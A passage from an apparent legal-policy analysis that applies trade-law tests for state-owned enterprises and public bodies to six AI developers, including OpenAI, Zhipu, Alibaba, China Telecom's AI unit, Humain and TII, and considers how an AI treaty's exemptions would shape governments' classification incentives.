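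Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is better evidence of who controls the company. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. It then sought assurances that the military would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes. When talks failed, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts military use of the models and contractors' use of them in Pentagon work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the label on 25 September 2026. In August, another court had found a separate designation unlawful.

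The government would not have needed to blacklist Anthropic if it had controlled the company. The blacklisting may still make other companies more compliant, but an outsider cannot easily measure that effect.

Only the ability-to-control test leaves any doubt about OpenAI's status. The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to prioritize certain government orders, and if general powers like this counted as the ability to control a company, every American developer would be a public body.

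### OpenAI's classified contract

A private company can still carry out a project for the state. In February 2026 OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified work by the Department of War (the Pentagon). WTO lawyers would analyze such a project under the rule on entrustment or direction.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) contains some of the contract's terms. The department may use the models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control, and not for domestic surveillance of Americans. OpenAI runs the service from its own cloud and keeps "full discretion" over its safety systems. Its engineers with security clearances help the government. OpenAI can end the contract if the department breaks it. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement.

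This does not look like direction, which requires some compulsion. OpenAI negotiated the terms and could have walked away, as Anthropic did, although Anthropic faced consequences for doing so. Entrustment is a closer call. Military planning is the government's job, but the department uses OpenAI's tool for it and still makes the decisions. It has not given OpenAI responsibility for defense. The evidence would be stronger if officers were directing the daily work of OpenAI's engineers, but the published terms do not settle whether they are.

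The analysis under WTO law would also end at an earlier step, because the SCM Agreement covers financial contributions and a company that sells a service to its own government does not pass on a grant, a loan or cheap goods to anyone. An AI treaty could borrow only the required link between a government's act and a company's act. It would have to replace the list of financial contributions with a list of AI activities, such as training a model or adapting it for military use.

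With that change, a rule on projects could cover the classified deployment and any version of a model that the department ordered. It would not cover the training of the general model, which OpenAI also sells to the public. If the department paid OpenAI to train a new model for targeting, the rule would cover that training run.

### Zhipu

Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of a Tsinghua University laboratory, has many state investors, none of which is known to hold a controlling stake. It went public in Hong Kong in 2026 and had 445.8 million shares in June, according to 智谱's *於2026年6月22日舉行之年度股東會投票表決結果* (2026). Five people from the founding group and three partnerships listed with them held 133 million of these, or 29.8 per cent. A fund linked to China's national social security fund held 1.5 per cent.

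That company filing names these holders because they had to abstain on one resolution, so it is not a full list of shareholders. Other state money is harder to trace. Two Hangzhou funds, one belonging to the city's construction group and the other to a district, joined a Zhipu financing round of more than 1 billion yuan in March 2025, according to 都市快报's *一家企业带动十余家伙伴落子* (2026). Several Beijing state funds stand behind JSC International, an investor in Zhipu's Hong Kong listing (新京报's *解禁日临近，智谱获近七成基石投资者表态长期持有*, July 2026). Zhipu's state money is therefore scattered and indirect, as the OECD found with most manufacturers that have large state stakes.

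Zhipu would probably count as private under the CPTPP, since nothing suggests that these holdings add up to more than half. The USMCA requires a closer look at the votes. Holders of about 78 per cent of the shares took part in the June meeting, so a simple majority required about 174 million votes. If the founders and the three partnerships had voted together against the state funds, the funds would have needed about 81 per cent of everyone else's votes to win. The funds are therefore far from controlling the company, unless a shareholders' agreement gives them special rights.

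These percentages change with new share issues. In July Zhipu sold 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, according to 每日经济新闻's *智谱：完成配售新H股募资约314亿港元* (2026). If the founding block bought none of them, its stake fell to about 28.6 per cent. Shareholders have also approved a Shanghai listing that would add between 2 and 8 per cent.

Zhipu would easily pass the condition on commercial activities. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports revenue of 954 million yuan in the first half of 2026, 86.5 per cent of it from selling access to its models online. Zhipu lost 2.07 billion yuan in the same period, but under the trade agreements the condition depends on whether a company aims to make a profit, not whether it makes one.

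The evidence that Zhipu has governmental authority is weak. Hangzhou officials helped Zhipu find customers, and the city's construction group built several systems with it, including software that predicts floods up to 24 hours ahead. Warning residents about floods is a governmental function, but supplying the software is not necessarily one. The answer could differ if the software issued binding evacuation orders, or if the city had made Zhipu responsible for the warnings.

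Under Commerce's classes, Zhipu's status depends largely on the state funds' combined stake. A significant stake could put it in the case-by-case class. If China again gave incomplete answers, as it did in DS437, Commerce could easily call Zhipu a public body, regardless of who actually runs it.

A joint venture can also have a different status from its parents. In October 2026, a Zhipu subsidiary and a Hangzhou state investor set up a 1 billion yuan venture fund, according to 东方财富网's *智谱、杭州国资等成立智能创投合伙企业* (2026). The state could control that fund without controlling Zhipu.

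### Alibaba

Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud-computing group, makes the Qwen models. Its shares trade in New York and Hong Kong, and a partnership of senior managers can nominate up to a simple majority of its directors. No state body is known to hold a large stake, so Alibaba is private under both trade agreements. A finer judgement about Alibaba, or about the three state-linked developers below, would require their latest filings or founding documents.

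A state fund took a 1 per cent stake in one of Alibaba's media subsidiaries in 2023, apparently with special rights. If those rights gave the state power over major decisions, that subsidiary might be an SOE under the USMCA. But the stake is not in the business that trains Qwen, and the treaty classifies each enterprise separately.

The Chinese government has strong influence over Alibaba as a regulator. In 2021 it fined the group 18.2 billion yuan for abusing its market position. Under the reasoning of the Indonesian nickel panel, a company does not become a public body because the government fines or licenses it, or because it helps with national policy. Alibaba's help includes leading work on AI for managing cities, a role the science ministry chose it for in 2017.

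Commerce would place Alibaba among companies with little or no formal state ownership and would need evidence that officials or Party bodies meaningfully control it. Minutes showing that Alibaba's Party committee had chosen which models to release would be strong evidence, but no such minutes are public. The ability-to-control test gives no clear answer, because the government has the same general powers over almost any company in China.

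### China Telecom's AI unit

China Telecom trains its own language models through a research institute and an AI subsidiary. The central government owns the parent company, which holds about 64 per cent of the listed telephone company. If the listed company controls the AI subsidiary, the state controls most of the subsidiary's votes. The subsidiary is then an SOE under both agreements, as long as it mainly sells services.

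That condition could matter, because a research unit that works only for its own group might not sell anything "to a consumer in the relevant market". The telephone company would still be an SOE, but the unit that trains the models might not be. A treaty that attached duties to SOEs would have to make parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' training runs. Otherwise, a government could avoid those duties by moving the training into an internal laboratory.

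The parent's stake is not enough to meet the governmental-authority test, but there is better evidence in a campaign that SASAC, the state-assets commission, has run since 2024 to make central state companies develop and use AI. The campaign applies to companies that the state owns and whose managers it appoints, whereas the Indonesian mining rules applied to every miner. The DS437 compliance panel accepted similar evidence about other Chinese state companies, so China Telecom's unit is probably a public body. Commerce would classify it as one based on the majority stake alone.

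Outsiders can see that the state wants China Telecom to work on AI, but not whether officials made decisions about particular models, such as how large to make them.

### Humain

Humain, a Saudi company, builds data centres and develops Arabic language models. The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund, launched it in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. In October 2025 the state oil company Aramco agreed in outline to take a significant minority stake. PIF would keep the majority.

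Humain is an SOE under both agreements because the Saudi state controls most of its votes through PIF. The CPTPP's exemption for sovereign wealth funds does not cover Humain, which sells computing and AI services. The text that Global Affairs Canada publishes requires a fund's vehicle to exist solely to manage or invest state assets.

Humain's duties would be light at first, because the CPTPP's main duties apply only above a revenue threshold, which young companies often don't reach. It could raise billions of dollars and build large data centres before those duties applied.

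The WTO test is harder to apply to Humain. The Saudi government plainly controls the company, whose chairman is also the prime minister. In the Turkish case, by contrast, the panel doubted that officers on a pension fund's board acted for the government. It is less clear that the prime minister uses Humain for a governmental function. The government's plan to reduce the country's dependence on oil includes AI, and an investigator could argue that Humain carries out that plan. Saudi Arabia could answer that Humain sells computing for profit, like any cloud company.

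The argument would depend on documents that are not public, such as PIF's instructions to Humain, Humain's contracts with ministries and any record of an obligation to serve them on special terms. Humain does, however, meet the ability-to-control test.

### The Technology Innovation Institute

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) is the applied-research arm of Abu Dhabi's Advanced Technology Research Council, a government body. It develops the Falcon language models and publishes their weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. It released the new Falcon-H1 family in 2025.

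TII is the closest of the six developers to the state, but it is probably not an SOE. It mainly does publicly funded research and gives its models away, so it fails the commercial-activities condition in both trade agreements.

The CPTPP's rules on non-commercial assistance can still apply to a body like TII, because they also cover help from a "state enterprise", which need not be commercial. The government council that set up TII also set up a company, AI71, to sell products built on Falcon. A model that everyone can download for free does not favour AI71. If TII gave AI71 a better model before anyone else, the transfer could count as non-commercial assistance to an SOE.

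Under WTO law, TII is probably either part of the government or a public body. It belongs to a government council, spends public money and carries out the research the council was set up to do. TII has no power to regulate people, but under the Appellate Body's ruling on NMDC, the Indian miner, a public body doesn't need that power. An investigator would still want to see TII's founding law and budget. If TII were independent enough from the council, it would be safer to classify it as a public body than as part of the government.

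### Where the five tests disagree

The table assumes that the classes Commerce wrote for China could apply by analogy elsewhere. "Open" means public evidence does not settle the answer.

| Developer | CPTPP | USMCA | Governmental authority | Commerce's classes | Ability to control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Private | Private | Private | Private | Private, if general legal powers do not count |
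| Zhipu | Probably private | Probably private | Probably private | Open | Open |
| Alibaba | Private | Private | Probably private | Probably private | Open |
| China Telecom's AI unit | SOE, if it mainly sells services | SOE, if it mainly sells services | Probably a public body | Public body | State |
| Humain | SOE | SOE | Open | State, by analogy | State |
| TII | Not an SOE | Not an SOE | Government or public body | State, by analogy | State |

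Only OpenAI and China Telecom are classified in much the same way under every test, though China Telecom's internal laboratory leaves some doubt. TII's classification differs between the trade agreements and the WTO test because the agreements cover competitors that a state has put into a market, while a WTO panel considers whether an entity has governmental authority, even if it sells nothing.

Humain presents the reverse problem. Its status under the trade agreements can be determined quickly from its voting rights, but applying the WTO test could take years of argument over what the Saudi government means by its economic plan.

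The CPTPP and USMCA definitions give the same result for all six developers, despite the effort negotiators put into minority control, because each developer has either a state majority or state investors with no visible power. The USMCA's wider definition would matter for a company like Zhipu if a shareholders' agreement gave a state fund a veto over its budget, and such agreements are often confidential.

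Commerce's classes and the ability-to-control test make it easiest to treat Chinese companies as public, because Commerce can fall back on its general study of China and the wording of the ability-to-control test does not exclude a government's general powers.

### Whether building frontier AI is a government's job

The governmental-authority test depends partly on what counts as governmental in the country concerned. No WTO panel has considered AI, and no country is publicly known to have declared training advanced models to be a task of government. A panel would therefore have to look to each country's ordinary practice.

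In the United States, practice strongly suggests that AI development is private work. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train the models, and the government buys access. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about the terms of a purchase. Proposals for public stakes are weak evidence to the contrary, because a government that takes 5 per cent of a company's shares is seeking part of the profits, not taking over the work.

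China has a more mixed set of developers. State telephone companies train models, but so do Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek, and city governments invest in private developers instead of replacing them. Commerce's theory about China does not settle whether AI development is governmental either, because China Telecom would help keep the state sector strong by laying cables as much as by training models. Under this theory, AI development by a private company with no state shareholders is no more governmental than retail sales.

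The case for calling AI research a governmental function is strongest in Abu Dhabi, where the government created a council for advanced research and put the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) under it. But the function is probably publicly funded research in general. Many governments run research institutes, and a panel could accept such an institute as public without deciding that every company training a large model in the country performs a governmental function. Saudi Arabia has chosen a company owned by its wealth fund, which looks more like an investment than a public service.

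The trade agreements also define governmental services in a way that would exclude nearly all AI services. They exempt services supplied "in the exercise of governmental authority", and a footnote in the USMCA text published by the International Trade Administration gives the phrase the same meaning as in the WTO's agreement on services. That agreement limits it to services supplied neither commercially nor in competition with other suppliers. TII gives its models away, but they compete with free models from Alibaba and others. The definition has no direct force in a subsidy case, but it suggests that trade negotiators did not consider a service governmental merely because a state body supplies it.

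Particular uses of AI are much easier to classify. Choosing military targets, deciding welfare claims and ordering an evacuation are governmental functions in most countries, whoever wrote the software. An army's use of a commercial model does not make the developer part of the army, any more than its use of commercial lorries makes the manufacturer part of it.

Training AI models could become a governmental function if a country reserved large training runs for state bodies, as many countries reserve the printing of banknotes. A licensing law would not be enough, because a licensed company is still doing its own work with the government's permission. If the government instead appointed a company to train the national model, set the model's specifications and paid for the work, one could reasonably argue that the company was carrying out a governmental function, at least for that model.

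### How an exemption changes which label a government wants

In subsidy disputes, exporting governments want their companies to count as private, because a public-body finding makes every cheap sale a possible subsidy. Under an AI treaty that exempted state programmes, a government would instead want its best developers to count as public, and its rivals would have to argue that those developers were private. If the treaty exempted private developers, governments would again want their developers to count as private. The table shows how both exemptions would apply to Zhipu, which has scattered state investors, and Humain, which has a state majority.

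| Developer | If state programmes are exempt | If private developers are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu | China gains by making Zhipu public and would need to change its ownership, board or legal duties | China gains by leaving Zhipu as it is |
| Humain | Saudi Arabia gains by keeping its majority | Saudi Arabia gains by selling shares, or by arguing that Humain has no governmental authority |

The cost of changing Zhipu's classification depends on the test. Under the CPTPP, the Chinese state could make Zhipu a state-owned enterprise by buying more than half of its shares or by gaining the power to appoint five of its nine directors. At the July price, half of Zhipu's roughly 465.6 million shares would cost about HK$370 billion, less the value of whatever state funds already hold. The appointment power would require no share purchase, but shareholders would have to change the company's articles.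 Chinese company law requires two-thirds of the votes cast for such a change, so the founding block could probably stop it. A new law could still give the state the appointment power.

Under the governmental-authority test, China could give Zhipu an official duty, such as running flood warnings for every city. Since the 2019 ruling attributes all of a public body's conduct to the state, the exemption might then cover the training of a model unrelated to floods. Under the ability-to-control test, the Chinese government could rely on the powers it already has. The test that covers the most companies in a subsidy case would therefore exempt the most developers under this clause.

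If the treaty exempted private developers, Zhipu would qualify without any changes. To dispute this, rival governments would have to prove that the state funds acted together or that officials ran the company, and most of the evidence would be in China. A government could even prefer many small stakes to one large one, because they would give it some influence over the developer without ending the exemption.

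Humain is state-owned, so an exemption for state programmes that used the CPTPP's definition would cover it without proof that its work served any public purpose. Humain could then sell computing worldwide and train models free of limits that bound OpenAI. Under the WTO test, Saudi Arabia would have to prove that Humain performed a governmental function, and might pass a decree to give it one.

An exemption for private developers would give Saudi Arabia a reason to reduce its stake in Humain. Selling shares to Aramco would not help, because the state also controls Aramco's votes. PIF would have to sell to outsiders until the state held no more than half of the shares and votes, and give up the power to appoint most of the board. Even then, the USMCA might still treat Humain as an SOE if PIF kept effective control. Under the governmental-authority test, Saudi Arabia might not have to sell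 anything, since a wholly state-owned company can count as private if nobody proves that it holds governmental authority.

Treaty drafters could easily make the mistake of relying on the CPTPP's definition of an SOE, which would cover Humain but not a government research laboratory such as TII. If the treaty exempted SOEs, Humain would be exempt but the laboratory would not. If it instead exempted every developer that was not an SOE, the reverse would be true. Neither result makes sense if the aim is to separate the state from private business. The drafters would need to name government bodies and research institutes separately and drop the definition's condition about commercial activities.

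Governments may also make opposite claims about the same company to different bodies. Saudi Arabia could tell the European Commission that Humain is an ordinary company, to avoid a subsidy finding, and tell AI inspectors that it is a state programme. Rivals would be tempted to do the reverse. A treaty could allow a government's earlier statements as evidence, but they would not be decisive, because a company can be private for one legal purpose and public for another.
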